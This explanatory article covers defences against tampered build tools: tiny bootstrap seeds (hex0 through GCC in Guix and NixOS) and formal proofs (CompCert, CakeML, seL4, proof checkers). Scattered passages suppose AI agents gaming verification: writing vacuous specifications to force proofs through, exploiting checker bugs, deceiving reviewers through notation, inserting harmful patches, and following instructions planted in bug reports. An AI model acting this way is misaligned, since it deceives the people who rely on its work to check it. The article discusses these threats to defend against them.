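| The age of the compiler | Wheeler recommends old compilers but gives no failure rates | The machine and other tools used in the test |
| The operating system and hardware | They differed in 1986, but common faults still appeared | The source code |

The figures for agents and languages exclude the 27 programs that never failed. These include every Codex program that passed the acceptance tests, so the choice of agent did matter, mainly because some agents made fewer mistakes.

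Each difference protects against a particular kind of fault. A second operating system wouldn't have corrected the students' geometry errors, but it could keep a tampered `strip` out of one side of a DDC test. A model from another company may overlook many of the same bugs, yet compromising the first company's weights wouldn't normally affect it. Both models could still follow the same planted instruction in a bug report.

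An old compiler is a better safeguard against a misaligned agent than an AI-written one in one respect. If Jonas can prove that his copy dates from 2005, he knows that no AI agent worked on it. However, a compiler that old may be unable to compile the source of minic 4, particularly if the developers used newer features of C. An agent could write him a compiler that supports those features, but he would then have to find out which model wrote it, what that model had access to, and whether it had also worked on minic.

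## Can trust start from something small enough to check?

Jonas can test minic with diverse double-compiling, but somebody built the other programs on his computer with older tools. If he traces each tool back to what built it, he eventually reaches the bootstrap seed, a set of ready-made binaries. One solution is to shrink the seed until a person can read it. Another is to require a mathematical proof about the finished program and verify that proof with a small checker.

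### A program that turns digits into bytes

Guix, a Linux-based operating system, used to build its packages starting from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries. The Guix manual's chapter *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes inspecting that much machine code as next to impossible. In 2023 the project began building its packages up from a 357-byte program called hex0.

Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, ignores any comments, and writes each pair of digits as one byte. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), which announced the change, includes part of hex0's own source. One line is equivalent to this:

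```
58    # take the top number off the stack
```

The digits 58 become the byte 01011000, which is the PC processor's code for the instruction in the comment. The source of hex0 is therefore its binary in readable form, so Guix counts the seed as source code. This seems fair, although the reader has to look up the processor's instruction codes. One developer estimated that checking the starting binaries by hand takes about two days.

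Jonas could also convert the source with ordinary text tools and compare the result with the seed. If he suspects those tools, he can use unusual ones that an attacker is unlikely to have prepared for. In *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, Faase describes writing a replacement for hex0 in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. Given hex0's source, the replacement produced a file identical to hex0.

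### From hex0 to a modern compiler

Each tool in the sequence is just capable enough to build the next. The early steps come from stage0, a project by Jeremiah Orians, and the later ones here follow live-bootstrap, which builds a small Linux system:

| Tool | Language of its source | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits | Writing programs byte by byte |
| hex1 and hex2 | Digits, then digits with simple labels | Jumping to a named place in a program |
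| M0 | Digits with labels | Writing instructions by name, as in an assembler |
| cc_x86 | Assembly | Compiling a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | That small part of C | Compiling somewhat more of C |
| GNU Mes | C and Scheme | Compiling the Tiny C Compiler (tcc) |
| tcc | C | Compiling an old version of GCC |
| GCC 4.0.4 and 4.7.4 | C | Compiling C++ |
| GCC 10.4.0 and 13.1.0 | C++ | Compiling Linux and other current software |

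In hex0, the programmer has to write how many bytes each jump covers, so adding one instruction in the middle of a program can change the numbers in many other places. Hex1 and hex2 save a lot of this work by calculating the distances from labels.

GNU Mes contains an interpreter for the language Scheme and a C compiler written in Scheme. A simple C compiler is enough to build the interpreter, which can then run the Mes C compiler to build tcc, a program that is harder to compile. This is slow because one interpreted program does all the compiling.

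The old versions of GCC are necessary because GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0. The standard C library on most Linux systems has needed Python since 2018. Such requirements are convenient for developers who already have the tools, but they lengthen the route from hex0. Guix has asked the maintainers of such software to take more responsibility for this.

### How small are the seeds?

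Published sizes vary because projects use different versions of the seed and sometimes count different things:

| System | Size of the seed | Other ready-made programs in the build |
|---|---|---|
| Guix in 2023 | 357 bytes | A 25 MiB program that runs the first build steps, and a kernel |
| Aux Foundation in 2025 | 256 bytes | The package manager Nix, and a kernel |
| live-bootstrap | 512 bytes | No operating system if it starts directly on the computer |
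| NixOS on PCs in 2026 | 181 bytes, as reported | Nix, a kernel, and compilers for some languages |

In one conversation in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024), developers gave the seed's size as 357, 256 and 190 bytes, and one admitted to not having upgraded an old copy. The 181-byte figure for NixOS is plausible because conyel, in *bootstrapping journey*, measured a hex0 seed of that size in StageX, a collection of packages built from source. Helsing's *Trusting trust*, the company's account of building Nix, gives 256 bytes for the NixOS seed, which matches the older version.

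Live-bootstrap's seed is 512 bytes because it has to fill the first sector of a disk. The program itself is shorter, and the seed also includes padding and a table of disk partitions.

The difference between 357 and 181 bytes hardly matters for security, because a person can read either. Guix's 25 MiB program was more than 70,000 times as large as its seed. The last column of the table is the best place to start when comparing these systems.

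### What else takes part in the build

NixOS adopted its new seed on 28 January 2026, and the old archives of ready-made tools are gone on the affected platforms, according to NixOS (2026). In a developers' chat that day, one participant listed what the build still needed besides source code: a PC-compatible processor with its firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that does the job of Nix, and the seed (NixOS, *Nixpkgs Stdenv*, 2026).

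Another participant pointed out that the Rust and Go compilers still started from binaries. A separate program, mrustc, can build Rust version 1.74, but reaching the current version from there would take about 20 successive builds, and the number keeps growing. Any change near the start would mean repeating much of that work.

In *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, Jansen (2025) removed the kernel and Nix from the list. The build starts live-bootstrap's 512-byte seed on a PC without an operating system. It builds tcc, then a small kernel called Fiwix, then GCC and Linux. Jansen's additions then build Nix and finally NixOS. Three runs in a virtual machine without a network connection each took 17 to 18 hours.

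Jansen still had to prepare the disk on an ordinary computer, whose operating system could have altered the files. The user also had no control over the firmware. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2022), Orians said it was unavoidable to assume that users have some trusted way to load the first binaries into memory.

Jansen's basic NixOS configuration also required the Rust compiler, which came prebuilt from the Rust project, so Jansen's success applies to most of the system but not all of it.

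The source code was sometimes hard to find because some download addresses no longer worked and some websites served files whose digests had changed. Jansen took some of the missing files from NixOS's stored copies, which Nix could check against the expected digests. In a forum thread with the same title as the thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, a user reported that the build had stopped because a checksum did not match. Jansen had moved a file to another hosting site, which changed the archive, so stopping the build was correct, though inconvenient.

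### Does a tiny seed stop the strip attack?

The NixOS experiment began with a tampered copy of `strip` among the ready-made programs in the seed. A build from hex0 starts without `strip`, so the first copy comes from source and no older copy can alter it. Malka and colleagues describe such builds as addressing this problem at its root.

This answer holds only if no other old binary can alter or replace the new tools. For example, a tampered kernel could change the new `strip` while saving it to disk. A tampered Nix could substitute another file. The ready-made Rust compiler couldn't affect C programs built before it, but it could tamper with Rust programs and with later versions of itself.

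Critics of the experiment argue that a build from a tiny seed is immune by definition, because a build that uses an old binary doesn't qualify as one. The definition is reasonable, but Tomas needs to know whether a particular build met it. Faase wrote an emulator for the early stages of live-bootstrap, which let him examine hex0's code and look for other binaries. The emulator was too slow to compile GNU Mes, so he instead logged which programs ran and which files they opened.

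Most users will download ready-made packages rather than wait 17 hours for an installation. They can still benefit if several independent parties run the full build and publish matching digests. Conyel reports that StageX's maintainers compare digests at every stage. The 2026 NixOS change covered only PCs, so users on other types of processor may still depend on the older, larger seed.

### A great deal of source to read

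Even a perfect build from hex0 will compile malicious source code. Jansen cites the backdoor in xz, which a build from a tiny seed would also have included. GCC alone has millions of lines of code, and building it from hex0 also requires several older compilers, libraries and utilities that somebody should read too.

The older compilers are reassuring because GCC 4.7.4 dates from 2014, before AI agents could have worked on it. But the bootstrapping tools are newer and still changing. Guix applies 31 patches to its first version of tcc, and an AI agent that maintains those patches could introduce a harmful change.

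A change to the seed itself would be much easier to review than an ordinary seed update, where reviewers see only a digest. A 181-byte seed has 362 hexadecimal digits, which fit on five 80-character lines, so Mara and Jonas could check every changed instruction.

### Why a checker can be simpler than the author

Proofs can replace reading some of the source, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer without having to trust whoever found it.

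A formal proof works similarly. Suppose logtrim has a table with 16 entries, numbered 0 to 15, and is about to read entry *i*. The program has already checked that *i* is not negative. Part of a proof that the read stays inside the table could look like this:

```
1.  i < 10                     the program has just tested this
2.  if i < 10, then i < 16     a fact of arithmetic
3.  i < 16                     from lines 1 and 2
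```

To accept line 3, a checker only has to confirm that line 2 has the form "if A, then B", that A is line 1, and that B is line 3. The proof of a large program may have millions of such steps, but the checker can use the same few rules throughout. An AI model can produce the proof by any method, including guessing, because the checker will reject any invalid step.

One use of this idea is proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it has a particular safety property. Silva and Pereira give the example of a proof that a program never reads outside an array. They note that such a proof doesn't rule out a Trojan horse, since malicious code can steal a password without reading outside an array.

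### CompCert and the limits of its proof

CompCert, a C compiler written mainly by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that if it successfully compiles a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the resulting assembly code behaves in a way the source allows. The proof checker Coq (now Rocq) verified the proof. It covers every such program, so Mara wouldn't need a separate proof for logtrim's translation.

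In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr ran Csmith on a range of compilers and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert did much better than the others. After about six years of processor time, they had found no program that its latest development version translated incorrectly.

They did find faults in earlier versions, in places where the proof didn't apply. One was in the front end, which reads the C source. Leroy had not yet fully verified the front end, and after their reports he extended the proof to cover more of it.

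Another fault was in the description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction on that processor has room for only a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but CompCert sometimes used −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as Leroy had described it, without that limit. The assembler rejected the impossible instruction, so users didn't get a wrong program in this case.

The proof also concerns CompCert's source, which an ordinary compiler turns into the binary that people run. Silva and Pereira point out that if someone compromises that binary, the guarantees no longer hold. An attacker could do this without finding a mistake in the proof.

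### A compiler that compiles itself inside a proof

Kumar, Myreen and colleagues addressed this gap in *CakeML: A Verified Implementation of ML* (2014). CakeML is a programming language whose verified compiler is itself written in CakeML. To get the first binary, the researchers used the proof system HOL4 to work out the compiled result as a series of logical steps, rather than running the compiler's source through an existing compiler.

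Let *C* be the compiler as a mathematical function, *c* its source code, and *b* the machine code that *C* produces from *c*. The argument then goes as follows:

```
for every valid program p, C(p) behaves like p
c is a valid program that computes C
C(c) = b
therefore b computes C
```

The first line is the compiler's correctness theorem. HOL4 proves the third line by calculating *C*(*c*), following the rules of its logic at each step. The conclusion is about the machine code *b* itself, so a hidden change like Thompson's would contradict the theorem.

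HOL4 is itself a program, compiled with an ordinary compiler. If an attacker had tampered with that compiler, HOL4 might accept a false theorem or save a different file from the one in the proof. This would be difficult, because the attacker would have to anticipate the proof and interfere in just the right way. The theorem also relies on an accurate description of the processor.

CakeML doesn't help Mara directly because logtrim is written in C. She could use CompCert, but then she would face the problem of CompCert's binary again.

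### Checking seL4's finished machine code

If nobody can prove a compiler correct, people can still check its individual translations, a method called translation validation. The best-known large example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Researchers had already spent about 20 person-years proving that its C source satisfied its specification, but they still had to trust GCC to compile it correctly.

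*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the proof to the binary. The researchers used an unmodified version of GCC and then did roughly the following:

1. They converted the C source into a mathematical description of what each function does.
2. They converted the machine code into a description of the same kind, working from a detailed model of the processor.
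3. Automatic solvers looked for a proof that the two descriptions matched.

The comparison covered the functions from the earlier proof, which came from about 9,500 lines of C. It succeeded for all of them at GCC's first optimisation level and for most at the second. If GCC had changed what one of these functions does, the comparison should have failed.

Because the method examines finished machine code, it can also detect changes made by a linker or `strip`, if the check runs after them. But it did not cover the assembly code or the operations that directly control the hardware, so a tool that added code outside the covered functions might go undetected.

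Silva and Pereira's own system, Charon, compares the two versions with arithmetic. It assigns a number to each part of the source, multiplies these numbers together, and does the same for the compiled program. To encode `a + b`, for example, one could assign 4 to *a*, 3 to the plus sign and 7 to *b*, and then use them as powers of successive prime numbers:

```
2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000
```

A different order of symbols gives a different product. Charon's rules are designed to give the source and the compiled program the same number when the compiler hasn't added or omitted anything. Charon isn't ready for logtrim yet, because it covers only a restricted form of C without pointer arithmetic, which ordinary C programs use constantly, and it produces simplified code for an imaginary processor with unlimited storage slots.

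### AI-written proofs for 123 libraries

The main obstacle to using proofs has been the work of writing them, and AI has greatly reduced that work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reports a project with its partner Theorem in which the model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For some libraries, Claude first found and fixed bugs that would have made the property false.

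People have to read such claims carefully. For example, one of these results covers a library for RISC-V processors and establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Suppose the set size were 64 bytes (an invented figure). The proof would cover all 2⁵¹² possible 64-byte inputs, far too many to test one by one. It wouldn't cover a 65-byte input, which an attacker could easily send. It also wouldn't cover programs that do several things at once, or parts of the library that the test programs never use.

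A program free of memory errors can still give the wrong answer. Counting alone is not a fair way to compare the 123 libraries with seL4, because the original seL4 proof covered what the kernel does, not just the absence of memory errors. The new proofs are still valuable, since attackers often exploit memory errors and few libraries had any proof before.

### What if AI writes every part?

Suppose Mara asks an agent to write logtrim, a specification, a proof that logtrim satisfies it, and the program that checks the proof. A fault in each part would have a different effect:

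| Faulty part | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The proof | An honest checker rejects it |
| logtrim | No valid proof exists, if the specification covers the fault |
| The checker | It may accept an invalid proof |
| The specification | A valid proof shows the wrong thing |

Mara doesn't have to trust the agent's proof, no matter how long or strange it is. She should get the checker from somewhere else, which is easy because good ones already exist. The specification is the hardest part to replace, because it has to describe what she wants from her own program.

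An agent might write the specification as "the output is never longer than the input". A program that deletes the entire log satisfies this, and so does one that sends the log to a stranger. A better specification would define which lines logtrim must keep and forbid it from using the network. Mara might not notice that these conditions are missing, especially if the specification is long and the checker has approved everything.

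A specification can also be one that every program satisfies. This happens, for example, if it covers only files that are empty and have at least one line, because no such files exist. An agent might write such a condition by mistake, or find that it makes a difficult proof succeed.

Experts make similar mistakes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with proofs about how several computers work together. It found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, but none in the verified protocols.

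General properties such as memory safety are easier to get right, because people can write one definition carefully and reuse it for many libraries. But they cover almost nothing about what a particular program is for.

### Faults in proof checkers

Proof checkers also have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. Such a bug can let someone prove a false statement and, from the resulting contradiction, any other statement. A person trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to rely on such a bug by accident, but an AI model that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to find one.

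The usual protection is to keep the code that checks proofs as small as possible. Using several independent checkers can add further protection. Metamath, a proof system with very simple rules, has a large library of mathematics that volunteers check with several programs, written by different people in different languages. One is only a few hundred lines of Python. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a second checker for Lean, which many AI systems use. This checker can verify Lean's main mathematics library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original.

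Separate checkers protect against a programming error in one of them, but all of them would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the same AI model wrote every checker, they could also all implement the same misinterpretation of the rules.

The way a proof system displays statements can also mislead readers. Wiedijk's *Pollack-Inconsistency* (2012) showed that many systems could print a proved theorem so that it looked like a false one. Users can define their own notation, so what appears on the screen may not be what the system proved. An agent that controls the notation could deceive Mara without finding a bug in the checker's logic. A proof may also rest on an extra assumption that the agent added. Good checkers can list all assumptions, but someone has to read the list to catch the addition.

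An attacker can also tamper with a proof checker's binary. In the 2022 Guix discussion, a participant described a backdoor that detects the proof checker and makes it accept the proof, and suggested running the checker on a system that isn't vulnerable to the attack under investigation. The participant added that some checkers for Metamath Zero, a successor to Metamath, are quite small even in machine code. People could inspect such a checker directly or build it from a tiny seed.

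Another option is to prove the checker correct. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the proof system HOL Light that was proved correct down to its machine code, using CakeML's compiler. The researchers did the proof in HOL4, so users who rely on it still have to trust HOL4, but they don't have to examine Candle's code.

### Comparing the two

Tiny seeds and proofs cover different parts of the problem:

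| | Tiny seed | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Years of volunteer work, then about 17 hours of computing for NixOS | About 20 person-years for seL4's source, though AI now does much of this kind of work |
| Coverage | Every tool the build makes from source | Only the programs and properties that somebody chose |
| Malicious source | Translates it faithfully | Excludes it if it breaks a proved property |
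| Tampered build tool | Excludes it if no old binary takes part | Excludes its effects if the proof covers the finished binary |
| What people must read | The seed and all the source | The specification, its assumptions and the models of language and processor |
| Remaining trust | Hardware, firmware and the way the seed gets into memory | Hardware, firmware, the checker and whatever built it |

For a whole operating system, the tiny seed is more practical at present, because it treats thousands of packages the same way and nobody has to define what each one should do. NixOS and Guix already use it for much of their software. But the seed would do little to stop an agent that puts a harmful line in logtrim's source, unless somebody reads that line.

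Proof is a better fit for a few small, important programs. The program that verifies provenance records on Tomas's machine is a good candidate because people can describe its main job fairly briefly. It must reject a package unless the signature, digest, builder and source all meet his requirements. A proof could cover every possible record up to a given size, including forged ones that nobody thought to test. Mara and Tomas would still have to agree on the requirements, and the proof would have to cover the binary that Tomas runs.
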